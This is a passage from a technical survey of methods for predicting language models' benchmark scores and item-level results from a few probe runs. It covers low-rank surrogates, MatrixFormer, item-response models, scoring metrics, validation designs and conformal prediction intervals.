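Unrelated benchmarks can look related when few models have scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the typical benchmark in their matrix has a correlation of 0.97 with its closest neighbour, but some of these correlations are based on only five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks have a correlation beyond ±0.9 about 4% of the time, so at least one of 100 unrelated candidates would nearly always look like an excellent predictor. A suite of safety tests had the weakest correlation with its closest neighbour, at 0.62.

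A few dozen complete runs would leave no gaps in the scores, but there would still be too few models. When Smola estimated the correlations for the pooled leaderboards from about a dozen models, a tenth of the total, every selection method he tried did no better than random choice.

### A network trained on artificial tables

The near-zero R² on the BenchPress matrix is partly due to the predictor. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) obtained better predictions from the same data with a neural network called MatrixFormer. It has about 78 million weights, far too many to learn from a table of 83 models, so they trained it on more than a million artificial tables. They gave these tables low-rank or similar structure and hid between 5% and 75% of the entries, some at random and some in patterns.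 Unlike the small network that Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried, MatrixFormer learned to predict hidden entries.

To use the network, a team gives it the source models' scores and the target's probe results as one table with gaps. In each of eight rounds, the network passes information between cells in the same row and then between cells in the same column. It then returns a probability distribution for each gap, and the mean is the prediction. Its weights don't change, so the team doesn't have to fit it to the benchmark data.

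Saha and colleagues compared it with Smola's predictor on his four main matrices, using 15 probes chosen by mutual information. Errors are root-mean-square, measured in standard deviations of each benchmark's scores.

| Score matrix | Share of cells known | MatrixFormer | Smola's predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 77% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
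| Earlier BenchPress matrix | 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 |

MatrixFormer helps where the table has many gaps. On the BenchPress matrix, Smola's predictor did about as well as the column means, while MatrixFormer's squared error was 41% lower. Even so, its error of 0.9 standard deviations is large. The metric explains part of the contrast with BenchPress's reported accuracy, because a few big misses can dominate a root-mean-square error but barely affect a median. Held-out models also have fewer known scores here, since many were never run on some of the 15 probes. Saha and colleagues didn't compare MatrixFormer with BenchPress's own algorithm, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

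These results give little reason to prefer MatrixFormer to a linear method when the table of a few dozen source runs is complete. MatrixFormer may be more useful for a team that combines its own runs with incomplete public scores.

### Sixteen items instead of five benchmarks

Running five whole benchmarks can require thousands of items. Krumdick and colleagues used individual items as probes instead. After testing a model on 16 items, they predicted its scores on 112 tasks it had not been tested on, with an average error of less than 7 points.

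The researchers used their complete response matrix of 65 models, with 55 as source models and 10 as targets in each of 20 random splits. They also divided the tasks at random. A target model could answer items from some tasks, and the surrogate predicted its scores on the others. The source models had answered items from every task, so the surrogate had already learned the properties of the items the target had not seen.

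The surrogate is the item-response formula from the previous section with four abilities per model. One general ability affects every item, and the other three can matter more for some items than for others. To estimate a target's abilities from very few answers, Krumdick and colleagues start from the source models' average abilities.

The method also adapts its probes to the target, updating its estimate of the abilities after each answer and choosing the item whose answer should most reduce the total variance of its predictions on the unseen tasks. Suppose there is only one ability, with a current variance of 1, and all items are equally sensitive to it (α = 1). An answer to an item with a pass probability of p reduces the variance to 1/(1 + p(1 − p)), so an item that the target has a 50% chance of passing lowers it by 20%, while one with a 90% chance lowers it by only 8%. With several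 abilities, the method also favours items that depend on the abilities most important for the unseen tasks.

Choosing items by their expected benefit divided by their expected token use reduced the tokens the target model needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to about 22,000. Choosing the items expected to use the fewest tokens, regardless of their information, didn't work well. After 128 items, the error was below 6 points. At around 1,000 items, a separate ridge regression for each task became more accurate than the low-rank surrogate, which suggests that four abilities leave out some real differences between models.

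The 7-point error is a mean and BenchPress's 4.6 is a median, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even if the errors were normally distributed, a median of 4.6 would correspond to a mean of about 5.4, and large misses would raise the mean further. Some of the 7 points is also unavoidable, because Krumdick and colleagues measured each task's score on 128 items whose results are partly random.

The test was easier than predicting a new benchmark for two reasons. The 163 tasks come from only 27 datasets, and many are parts of the same dataset, such as individual MMLU subjects, so a random division often puts closely related tasks on both sides. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering and now include most frontier models. Krumdick and colleagues say a preliminary check suggests similar results for reasoning models.

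BenchPress can use scores that developers have already published, but its probes are whole benchmarks. The item-based method needs only a few probe items from each new target, but someone must first run every source model on all the items, including those from benchmarks that later models will skip. The item-based method seems the better fit for a team that can do a few dozen full runs and expects to test many similar models afterwards.

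## Predicting individual answers and outputs

A surrogate can predict a benchmark score accurately while mispredicting many individual items, because the errors partly cancel in the average.

Let y_i be the target model's result on item i (1 or 0) and p̂_i the surrogate's prediction. The error in the predicted score is

(1/N) Σ (p̂_i − y_i)

so predictions that are too high offset predictions that are too low. If the errors average zero and are unrelated across items, the typical error in the score is the typical item error divided by √N. With an item error of 0.4 and 1,000 items, that is 0.4/√1000, or 1.3 percentage points. Yet an item error of 0.4 is no better than predicting 0.8 for every item when each has an 80% chance of success.

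Predicting each item separately doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the average score, because errors shared across items don't cancel. If every prediction is five points too high, their average is also five points too high. Bowyer and colleagues tried a version of Anchor Points that predicts every unmeasured item, and it estimated the full score less accurately than the simple weighted mean.

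### How to score item predictions

The surrogate should return a probability of success for each item. Item response theory does this directly, while a truncated SVD fitted to zeros and ones can return values such as 1.1, which we have to clip.

The Brier score is the average squared error:

(1/N) Σ (p̂_i − y_i)²

Always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25, and lower is better. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* that if an item's true chance of success is p and the surrogate predicts q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from randomness in the model's answers, and no surrogate can remove it.

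Log loss is the average of −ln(the probability given to the actual result). Always predicting 0.5 gives 0.693. Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. If the surrogate gives the model a 99% chance of passing an item and the model fails it, the squared error is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, but the log loss is 4.6 and has no maximum.

Predictions are well calibrated if the model passes about 70% of the items that the surrogate gives a 70% chance, and so on for other probabilities. Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* measures this with the expected calibration error. It sorts the predictions into ten equal-width bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of results. Predicting the model's true average success rate for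 every item gives an error of zero, so good calibration doesn't show that a surrogate can distinguish items the model is likely to pass from those it is likely to fail.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the predicted probabilities rank successes above failures. The curve plots the share of successes above each possible cut-off against the share of failures above it. The area underneath equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Any constant prediction gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it can be high even when their values are badly wrong. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that assigns 0.51 to every success and 0.49 to every failure, which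 has an AUC of 1.

A team that wants to find failures also has to choose a cut-off and flag the items whose predicted scores fall below it. Recall on failures is the share of the model's failures that the team flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that the model fails.

### A surrogate that is right on 92% of items

Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 items. The surrogate flags 60 items, 40 of them correctly.

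| | Model fails | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 880 | 940 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The surrogate is correct on 40 + 880 = 920 items, or 92%, but always predicting success would be correct on 90%. Its precision in predicting failures is 67%, and its recall is only 40% because it misses 60 of the 100 failures. If we count every unflagged item as a pass, the predicted score is 94%, while the true score is 90%. The 20 false alarms offset 20 of the 60 missed failures, which leaves the predicted score 40 items too high.

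Now suppose the surrogate flags 100 items, still only 40 of them correctly. The predicted score is exactly 90%, but the surrogate is wrong on 120 items. Its agreement falls to 88%, which is lower than it would be if the surrogate always predicted success.

Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags can correct the predicted score without identifying more failures. In the original example, suppose the surrogate assigns each flagged item a 33.3% chance of success and each unflagged item a 93.6% chance, which are the true pass rates of the two groups. The probabilities then add up to 900, the true number of successes.

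| Measure | Surrogate | Predicting 0.9 for every item |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 90% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| Log loss | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Recall on failures (flagging below 0.5) | 40% | 0% |

The right baseline for a Brier score of 0.070 is 0.090, the score from always predicting the model's own average pass rate. Always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25, but most of the difference between 0.25 and 0.070 comes from the model's high pass rate.

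### Predicting which option a model picks

When items have a fixed list of answer options, a surrogate can predict which option a model will choose. Vivek and colleagues did this for the six language tasks from their ranking test, each with two or three options. They again used 10 random source models and 77 target models.

The anchor-point predictor fits a separate straight line for each unmeasured item, relating the source models' confidence on that item to their confidence on the anchor point that represents it. The target model answers the anchor points, and the lines convert its confidence on them into predictions for every other item. Agreement is the share of items for which the predicted probabilities and the target model's actual probabilities are highest for the same option.

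| Prediction | Items the target ran | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a random source model | 0 | 0.54 |
| Average the source models' predictions on each item | 0 | 0.60 |
| Copy the most similar source model | 10 | 0.79 |
| Anchor Points | 10 | 0.80 |
| Anchor Points | 100 | 0.81 |
| Copy the most similar source model | All | 0.81 |

The column-mean baseline is 0.60, so ten items per task provide a lot of information. But 90 more add almost nothing, and copying the most similar source model is nearly as accurate as fitting the lines. Most of the benefit seems to come from identifying which kind of model the target is.

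Agreement varied widely between target models. With ten anchor points, its standard deviation ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 depending on the task, which Vivek and colleagues attribute to outlier models that don't follow the source models' correlations. For one model, Falcon-7B, they used 60 source models and 30 anchor points on a sentiment task and reached 92% agreement. The column means averaged 74% on that task, with 10 source models. Even for Falcon-7B, the anchor points predicted a small group of unusual items badly, regardless of the random seed or the number of anchor points.

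These are old models and short classification tasks. Agreement also treats all items alike, so we can't work out recall on failures from it.

### Items that no model has run

A surrogate fitted to a response matrix can only predict items that the source models have run. Pacchiardi and colleagues wanted to predict results on new questions, including ones without a known answer, so they added information about each question's text. Their method has four steps:

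1. Collect results for the source models on a large set of items.
2. Choose 100 of these as reference items, and describe each model by its results on them.
3. Train one classifier to predict success from a model's reference results and the features of an item.
4. Run a new model on the 100 reference items and apply the classifier to any other question.

The item features come from a text-embedding model. The classifier uses either the question's embedding or its similarity to each reference item. The best classifier was usually XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

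Pacchiardi and colleagues used two datasets. The first covered 4,285 items and 30 models from various developers. They trained the classifier on 18 models, used four to choose its settings and tested it on eight from two other developers. The second covered 37,529 reasoning items and 14 OpenAI models. They used ten older models for training and validation, and tested the classifier on four versions of GPT-4.

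They measured accuracy by AUC, for which a constant prediction gives 0.5. On new questions from the same datasets as the training questions, their classifier did only slightly worse than one trained separately for each target model. Their classifier needed 100 results from the target, while the separate classifiers needed 3,000 in the first collection and about 26,000 in the second. Choosing the reference items at random worked about as well as choosing them by clustering or factor analysis.

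The method was much less reliable on new kinds of questions. In four of the seven tests that held out whole datasets, at least one simpler predictor had a higher AUC. These predictors left out either the new model's results or the source models' results. When arithmetic was held out, the version with random reference items had an AUC below 0.4, so it tended to rank failures above successes.

More results from the target model would not solve this, since even classifiers trained on thousands of the target's own results did badly on some of the new kinds of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the text embeddings don't reliably capture what makes a question hard for a model, though they suggest that randomness in the models' answers may also limit any predictor.

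### How much does knowing the item help?

The Stanford competition tests this kind of prediction on benchmarks that entrants have not seen. For each AI system and benchmark, a program receives a description of the system, the text of the items and up to 31 of the system's graded answers, then predicts the system's results on other items. Teams could submit code until 20 November 2026, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*. The main measure averages the Brier scores after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 answers, with half weight on the first and last.

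Ergun and colleagues entered a program that ignores the items completely. It gives every item in a benchmark the same probability:

(2m + s)/(2 + n)

where n is the number of answers seen, s is the number that were correct, and m is a starting estimate based on public results. If m is 0.5 and a system gets its first three answers right, the prediction is (1 + 3)/5, or 80%.

This program had an average Brier score of 0.188 in its single online test, 25% lower than the 0.25 that always predicting 0.5 would score. On public data covering 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks, it improved as follows.

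| | No answers | 31 answers | Always predicting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.253 | 0.174 | 0.25 |
| Log loss | 0.699 | 0.518 | 0.693 |

Its expected calibration error also fell, from 0.241 to 0.061. But its AUC within any one benchmark is exactly 0.5, because it can't distinguish one item from another. All of the improvement comes from learning each system's average.

Estimating an average from 31 answers adds only about 3% to the Brier score, so a program given every true average would still have scored about 0.17 on this data. That score is a better baseline, and a surrogate has to score below it to show that it has learned anything about individual items.

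Shan and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate each system's accuracy and to rate how hard each question would be for a typical system. They then simulated the competition with and without these two parts of their entry.

| Predictor | Average Brier score | Brier score before the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| The system's own graded answers | 0.202 | 0.250 |
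| Without either estimate from Claude | 0.201 | 0.250 |
| With question ratings | 0.199 | 0.244 |
| With accuracy estimates | 0.194 | 0.221 |
| With both | 0.192 | 0.216 |

The question ratings helped much less than the accuracy estimates. In a separate analysis of five large benchmarks, Claude's accuracy estimates explained 69 to 91% of the differences between systems on all except a fact-recall benchmark, while its ratings explained only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions.

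A team with a few dozen complete source runs is in a better position because it can measure an item's difficulty directly by the share of source models that pass it. A natural baseline is an item-response model with a single ability and equal sensitivity for every item, which combines each item's difficulty with the target's overall level. Further components are useful for item prediction only if they improve on this baseline by identifying items that are unusually easy or hard for the target.

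### Predicting text

To apply the emulator method to free-form outputs, we could embed every source model's answer to every item and put the embeddings in a table. We could still run the SVD, but its prediction for an item would be a weighted combination of the source models' embeddings for that item. If half the source models answer "Paris" and half answer "Lyon", the prediction may fall between the two and match neither. Even a good prediction would be an embedding, and we would need another model to turn it into text.

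Helm and colleagues use embeddings for a more limited purpose. Their method, described earlier, places models on a map by how similar their answers are and predicts a model's benchmark score from its position. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* tests the method by holding out one model family at a time. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with the errors of two baselines, the source models' mean score and the target model's average on the same random items.

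| Benchmark | Source models' mean | Sample average, 16 items | Map, 16 items | Sample average, 64 items | Map, 64 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 13.1 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| WMT-14 (translation) | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 23.4 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

The map uses the text of the target's answers but not their grades, so it could help where grading is expensive. It does worst on mathematics, possibly because an embedding model can give very similar vectors to a correct and an incorrect solution.

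Their follow-up study, *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, removes the requirement that all models answer the same questions. Helm and colleagues compare two models' answers to every pair of questions and give more weight to pairs with similar wording. A model's answers on some benchmarks can then help predict its score on others. In a test with only ten models, the method's average errors were 12.0 and 8.1 points on two collections of benchmarks, compared with 13.9 and 10.9 for low-rank completion of the score matrix.

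Both versions summarise a model's text in a few numbers and then predict an average score. Neither predicts what the model will write.

### Low-rank structure inside one model

The probabilities from which a language model generates text also have low-rank structure. At each step, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

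In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arranged one model's logits in a table. Each row is a prompt, and each column pairs a continuation with a possible next token. Each cell holds that token's logit after the model reads the prompt followed by the continuation. They used up to 10,000 prompts and up to 10,000 continuations, and kept only 50 likely tokens per continuation to limit the table's size.

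In tables built from several open models, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α usually slightly above 0.5. The squares of the singular values have a finite sum only if α is above 0.5. In that case, for any chosen relative accuracy, a fixed number of components is enough to approximate the table, however large it becomes. An untrained model had an α of about 0.37, and the low-rank structure appeared early in training.

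However, "low-rank" has a much weaker meaning here than for emulators. For the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7b, α was 0.536. If the power law held exactly in a table with 10,000 rows, the first five components would account for about 30% of the sum of squares and the first 500 for about 76%. The emulators described earlier often captured more than 99% of the variance with three to ten components.

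Golowich and colleagues then used this structure to generate text. They found weights that made a target prompt's row approximately equal to a weighted sum of other prompts' rows. For each new token, they ran the model on all those other prompts, each followed by the text generated so far, combined the logits with the same weights, and sampled from the result.

They tested the method on 50 prompts from Wikipedia, generating five continuations of 15 tokens for each. At each position they compared the method's token probabilities with the model's using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Overall, the method came closer to the model than did an earlier training checkpoint or the same model with a shortened context. It was less accurate when the other prompts were random sequences of tokens, but it still beat both baselines.

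This method produces an answer by sampling a plausible continuation from an approximation of the model's probabilities. Finding the weights requires that model's logits on the target prompt, so the method doesn't predict the output of a model that nobody has run. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) studies how to learn an approximate copy of a model with this structure, also by querying the model for its logits.

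Golowich and colleagues found that different models' tables have similar relationships between prompts. This could eventually be relevant to surrogates because a team might be able to find the weights with one model and use them with another, but the paper leaves this to future work. Even if this works, generating each token would require running the target model on every prompt in the weighted sum, which takes far more compute than running it on the original prompt.

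## Checking the surrogate before relying on it

A standard Gaussian process emulator reproduces every training run of a deterministic simulator exactly, so only runs left out of the fit can test it. *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators* (Bastos and O'Hagan, 2009) describes such tests, most of which also work for evaluation data.

### Checks for emulators

The best test uses new simulator runs spread across all the settings where people will use the emulator. Otherwise the emulator may pass every check and still be wrong in a region that no test run covers. When new runs would take too many resources, researchers can leave out one existing run at a time, fit the emulator to the others and predict the missing one. With 20 runs this gives 20 test errors, but it can't expose problems in a region with no runs.

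If the emulator states its uncertainty, we can also check whether its errors are as large as they should be. Bastos and O'Hagan divide each error by the predicted standard deviation:

standardised error = (simulator's value − prediction) / predicted standard deviation

About 95% of these values should lie between −2 and 2. The pattern of exceptions helps to find the cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
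|---|---|
| One large error | A local problem, which a few more runs nearby can confirm |
| Large errors of the same sign in one region | The emulator's overall trend is wrong there |
| Large errors close to training runs | The output changes faster than the emulator assumes |
| Large errors everywhere, with no pattern | The predicted uncertainty is too small |
| Almost no errors of normal size | The predicted uncertainty is too large |

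Another check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. Bastos and O'Hagan tested an emulator trained on 150 runs of a simulator of how plants reflect light. Only 80 of 100 new outputs fell inside the emulator's 95% intervals. Plotting the errors against each input showed that the simulator behaved differently when one input exceeded 700. They gave the emulator a more flexible trend for that input, took the logarithm of the output and moved 50 of the test runs into the training set. The new intervals contained 47 of the 50 remaining outputs.

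Coverage can look fine when the errors are implausible as a group. Suppose an emulator expects its errors at two similar settings to have a correlation of 0.9. Errors of +1.5 and −1.5 standard deviations are unremarkable individually. But the emulator expects the gap between them to have a standard deviation of only 0.45, and the actual gap is 3. The Mahalanobis distance detects this:

D = e^T V⁻¹ e

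Here e is the list of errors and V is the table of their predicted variances and covariances. For a good emulator, D should be close to the number of test runs. This example has 2 test runs, but D is 45.

Bastos and O'Hagan give an artificial example with 20 training runs and 25 test runs. The 95% intervals contained 23 of the 25 test outputs, which is about right, but D was 70 when its expected value was 25. The emulator had assumed too smooth a function where one input was small. After they added the test runs and five others to the training set, D on 30 new runs was 51, closer to the expected 30 but still high.

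### The same checks on evaluation data

A language model's score varies between runs, so the expected error has to include that variation. Suppose the surrogate's prediction has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and repeated runs of the same model have one of 2 points. The combined standard deviation is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points. An error of 4.5 points is then 1.8 standard deviations, which is acceptable. Dividing by 1.5 alone would give 3 and wrongly suggest a fault in the surrogate.

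Bastos and O'Hagan's checks are for simulators with a single output, but a low-rank surrogate predicts each model's results on all the benchmarks. One wrong coefficient shifts many of those predictions together, so testing 20 models on 100 benchmarks provides much less evidence than 2,000 independent tests would.

With only 20 test models, coverage is also a weak check. If a surrogate's 90% intervals for a benchmark actually contain only 80% of results, they will still contain at least 18 of the 20 about one time in five. Plotting the standardised errors against release date, size and developer also helps, because a pattern may be visible before the coverage looks wrong.

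The result also depends on which source runs a team has. Hutchings and colleagues measured this for their emulator by fitting it to 100 random sets of training runs and testing each version on the same 100 inputs. Anyone with a public table of several hundred models can do the same with random sets of 30 source models.

### Four ways to hold data out

| Held out | What the surrogate can still use | Use that the test justifies |
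|---|---|---|
| Random cells | Many other results for the same model | Filling gaps for models already in the table |
| Whole models, except their probes | Close relatives of the target | Predicting another version of a familiar model |
| Whole families, except their probes | Unrelated models, including newer ones | Predicting a new family of similar ability |
| Everything after a date | Only what existed at that date | Predicting future releases |

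Testing on randomly hidden cells usually gives the lowest error. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) reports an R² above 95% for a small neural network on a random split of results from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Those results include the same models with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt, so a random split can put one of two nearly identical experiments in the training set and the other in the test set. BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points was also measured on randomly hidden cells.

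Holding out whole models is closer to how a team would use a surrogate, since a new target has results only on its probes. Holding out families also removes the target's close relatives, but grouping models by developer may not be the right way to define a family. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found no clear increase in BenchPress's error when they removed all other models from the target's developer, but the error increased when they removed every model whose scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with the target's. A strict test might therefore have to leave out models with similar results, whoever made them.

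Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a date split, predicting each of 27 models from models released before it. They had 23 source models for DeepSeek-R1 and 59 for GPT-5.1, which is close to the few dozen runs considered here. However, the split uses the models' release dates, so it can include an older model's score published after the target came out. They had also chosen BenchPress's settings using the full May 2026 table. Both effects are probably small, but a strict date test would use only information available when the target was released. The next section covers the results.

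### Repeating every choice inside each fold

A fold is one round of holding out data, fitting the surrogate and testing it. The held-out model must not influence anything the surrogate uses, including the results of steps that seem harmless.

Including the target model in the table used to fit the surrogate leaks its scores into the check. Suppose seven source models average 50% on a benchmark and the target scores 74%. Including the target raises the mean to 53%, so even the column-mean baseline's error falls by three points. The SVD can leak more, because a component can capture what is unusual about the target. Keeping every component would then reproduce the target's row exactly, however unusual the model is, and a team would wrongly conclude that its components can represent new models.

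Choosing a rank or probe set by its test error also makes that test error understate the true error. Suppose 20 settings all have a true error of 5.0 points, and a small test measures each with an independent standard error of 0.5. The lowest measured error will be about 4.1 points, or about 3.4 with 1,000 settings. Probe sets that share benchmarks have correlated errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

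The solution is to put a second round of testing inside the first:

1. Hold out a model or family.
2. Split the remaining models again, and use these inner splits to choose the rank, penalty and probes.
3. Compute the column means, scales and components from all the remaining models, using the chosen settings.
4. Give the surrogate the held-out model's probe results, predict the rest and record the errors.
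5. Repeat for every model or family.

With 30 source models and five possible ranks, leaving out one model at a time in both rounds takes 30 × 29 × 5 = 4,350 fits, which is feasible because the SVD of a 30-row table is fast. The selected probes may differ between folds, so the resulting error describes the whole procedure rather than one particular probe set. The team then runs the same procedure on all 30 models to build the surrogate it will use.

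Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose most of their settings this way. BenchPress had the lowest inner error of the 203 configurations that could predict every cell, at 5.20 points. Its error on the outer test cells was lower, at 4.63, because the outer fits had more data. They fixed the rank at two after an earlier test on the same matrix, rather than choosing it inside the folds. Somewhat reassuringly, the same configuration again had the lowest median error, at 4.43 points, on an updated table from August 2026 with 129 models and 253 benchmarks.

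The probes were chosen without separate test models. Trying all 53,130 sets of five low-cost benchmarks reduced the error only from 4.55 to 4.47 points.

### Which error to report

Suppose a surrogate predicts ten benchmarks with errors of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 35 points. The median error, which describes a typical benchmark, is 3 points. The mean is 6 because the one large error raises it, and the worst error is 35.

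| Measure | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Median error | Whether a typical prediction is good enough for a rough scorecard |
| Mean error | Whether to use the surrogate when the cost of a mistake grows in proportion to its size |
| Worst error, or a high percentile | Whether to skip a test when one large mistake would do serious harm |
| Ranking accuracy | Which models or checkpoints to keep |

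The median would still be 3 if the largest error were 90. The worst error can depend on one unusual case and tends to grow with the number of tests, so a high percentile is often more stable if there are enough test results to estimate it. None of these measures shows whether the surrogate finds rare failures within a benchmark, which a later section covers.

Percentage errors can mislead when scores are low. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on each benchmark from the other benchmark most closely correlated with it. For OmniDocBench 1.5, a document-reading test, the median error was only 2.4 points but 132% of the true score.

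A surrogate can rank most pairs of models correctly and still miss some of the best ones. BenchPress ranks 83.8% of pairs correctly, but its predicted top 10% on a typical benchmark contained only 72.4% of the true top 10%. Its predicted top 30% contained 83.9% of the true top 30%. These rankings included many true scores, so they would probably be less accurate if every score were a prediction. A team that wants the best checkpoint could use the surrogate to remove weak candidates, then test a generous shortlist in full.

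The measure also affects the choice of probes. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected five probes for ranking accuracy instead of median error, they kept GPQA Diamond and Codeforces but replaced the other three with tests of web browsing, reading comprehension and using a computer screen.

### When BenchPress's predictions are reliable

BenchPress's error varied about 40-fold across the 84 models. The median error was below 15% of the true score for 74 of them. The average error across all models is therefore a poor guide to how much to trust a prediction for any one model.

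Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 factors that might explain the error. They checked whether some correlated with the error, and tested others by removing data and measuring how the error changed. Eight factors had a clear effect on both point errors and percentage errors.

Predictions were less accurate on benchmarks where scores vary widely between models. They were more accurate on benchmarks with scores from many models, and on benchmarks that had a correlation of at least 0.85 with another benchmark. A model's scores were easier to predict when many of its other scores were known, when another model's scores correlated closely with its own, or when the fitting data included recent models. Reasoning models were easier to predict than other models, and high-scoring models were easier than low-scoring ones.

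A factor may still matter even if its effect isn't statistically significant. Removing models from the same developer gave a p-value of 0.011 for percentage errors, just above the cut-off of 0.01. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the factor had no effect.) The test for an effect of model size was weak because only 25 models had published sizes.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos then trained small neural networks to estimate how large each prediction's error would be. The inputs include how much data there is for the model and benchmark, how strongly each correlates with its closest neighbours, and how much BenchPress disagrees with other prediction methods. Sorting the predictions by estimated risk gave the following errors.

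| Predictions kept | Median error |
|---|---|
| All | 4.6 points |
| Most trusted 60% | 3.10 points |
| Most trusted 40% | 2.51 points |
| Most trusted 20% | 1.83 points |

This could help a team decide which benchmarks to run, but some of the improvement may come from benchmarks where all models score about the same. The column mean would also predict those scores well, so a fair comparison needs the column mean's error on the same cells. The test also hides cells at random, so the networks were trained on other results for the same models. It therefore doesn't show that they would identify an unfamiliar kind of model as risky.

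### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses the errors on held-out cases to build an interval around a new prediction. As *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) explains, the method needs no correct model of the data. With n held-out errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, it uses the error in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when we sort them from smallest to largest. The brackets mean rounding up.

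Suppose we fit a surrogate, test it on 20 other models and record the size of its error on one benchmark for each. For a 90% interval, we take the 19th smallest error, because ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = 19. If that error is 8 points and the prediction for a new model is 70%, the interval runs from 62% to 78%. The new model's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 21, so the chance that it is no larger than the 19th smallest of the original 20 is at least 19/21, or about 90.5%.

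Having few held-out models limits the coverage we can guarantee. For 95% coverage, we would have to use the largest of the 20 errors. For 99%, the formula calls for the 21st smallest error, which doesn't exist, so we would need at least 99 held-out models. We also can't use the 20 models to fit the surrogate. Using leave-one-out errors avoids this loss of data, but the simple guarantee no longer applies.

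Conformal intervals can also be very wide. BenchPress scales each interval by the prediction's estimated risk, but its 90% intervals are still about 27 points wide. Its 95% intervals are about 35 points wide. They would be about 27 points wide if the errors had the same median but were normally distributed, without the long tail of large errors.

Adding source models narrows the prediction intervals at first. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 23 well-covered benchmarks and varied how many models' scores BenchPress was given on each. With five scores, the median width of an 80% interval was 32.3 points. It fell to 25.3 with ten scores and 23.3 with 15, but only to 23.0 with 20. At every setting, between 79.8% and 80.0% of the intervals contained the actual score.

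The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any held-out case would not change the joint probabilities. A new kind of model can break this assumption. If the 20 test models all answer directly and the target writes a long chain of thought first, we have no reason to expect its error to be equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs.

Coverage can also be correct on average but poor for one group of models. If the intervals contain the true result 95% of the time for the 90% of models that are familiar, but only 45% of the time for the other 10%, overall coverage is still 90%.

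A change of settings may be enough to make a coverage guarantee unreliable. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets, varying the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. Checking coverage only under the calibration settings substantially overstated reliability under other settings. The study concerns the models' own answers, not a surrogate's predictions, but the guarantee relies on the same assumption in both cases.

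*Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) describes methods that weight the held-out errors differently when exchangeability fails. A team could give more weight to source models that resemble the target. With 20 models, however, only two or three might be similar enough to matter, and for a new kind of model there may be none.

Another option is to derive intervals from an explicit statistical model. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for untested members of a model family, for example by using results from small Qwen 2 models to predict a larger one. These intervals depend on the assumed relationship between size and performance being right, but they don't require the small and large models to be exchangeable.

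### Accepting some bias for a narrower interval

Low-rank structure can also make intervals narrower. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, study votes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. (A tensor is a table that can have more than two dimensions, such as models, tasks and languages.) They model the chance that people prefer model a to model b in category t as

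1 / (1 + exp(−(T_at − T_bt)))

where T_at is model a's unknown score in that category. Their main dataset has 30 models, ten categories and 81,150 votes. Three components account for about 95% of the sum of squares in the table of estimated scores.

The simplest method estimates each category separately. Li and colleagues instead fit one table of rank three, so votes about coding can help estimate scores in mathematics. They then correct the result using votes left out of that fit and compute a confidence interval from the estimated variance.

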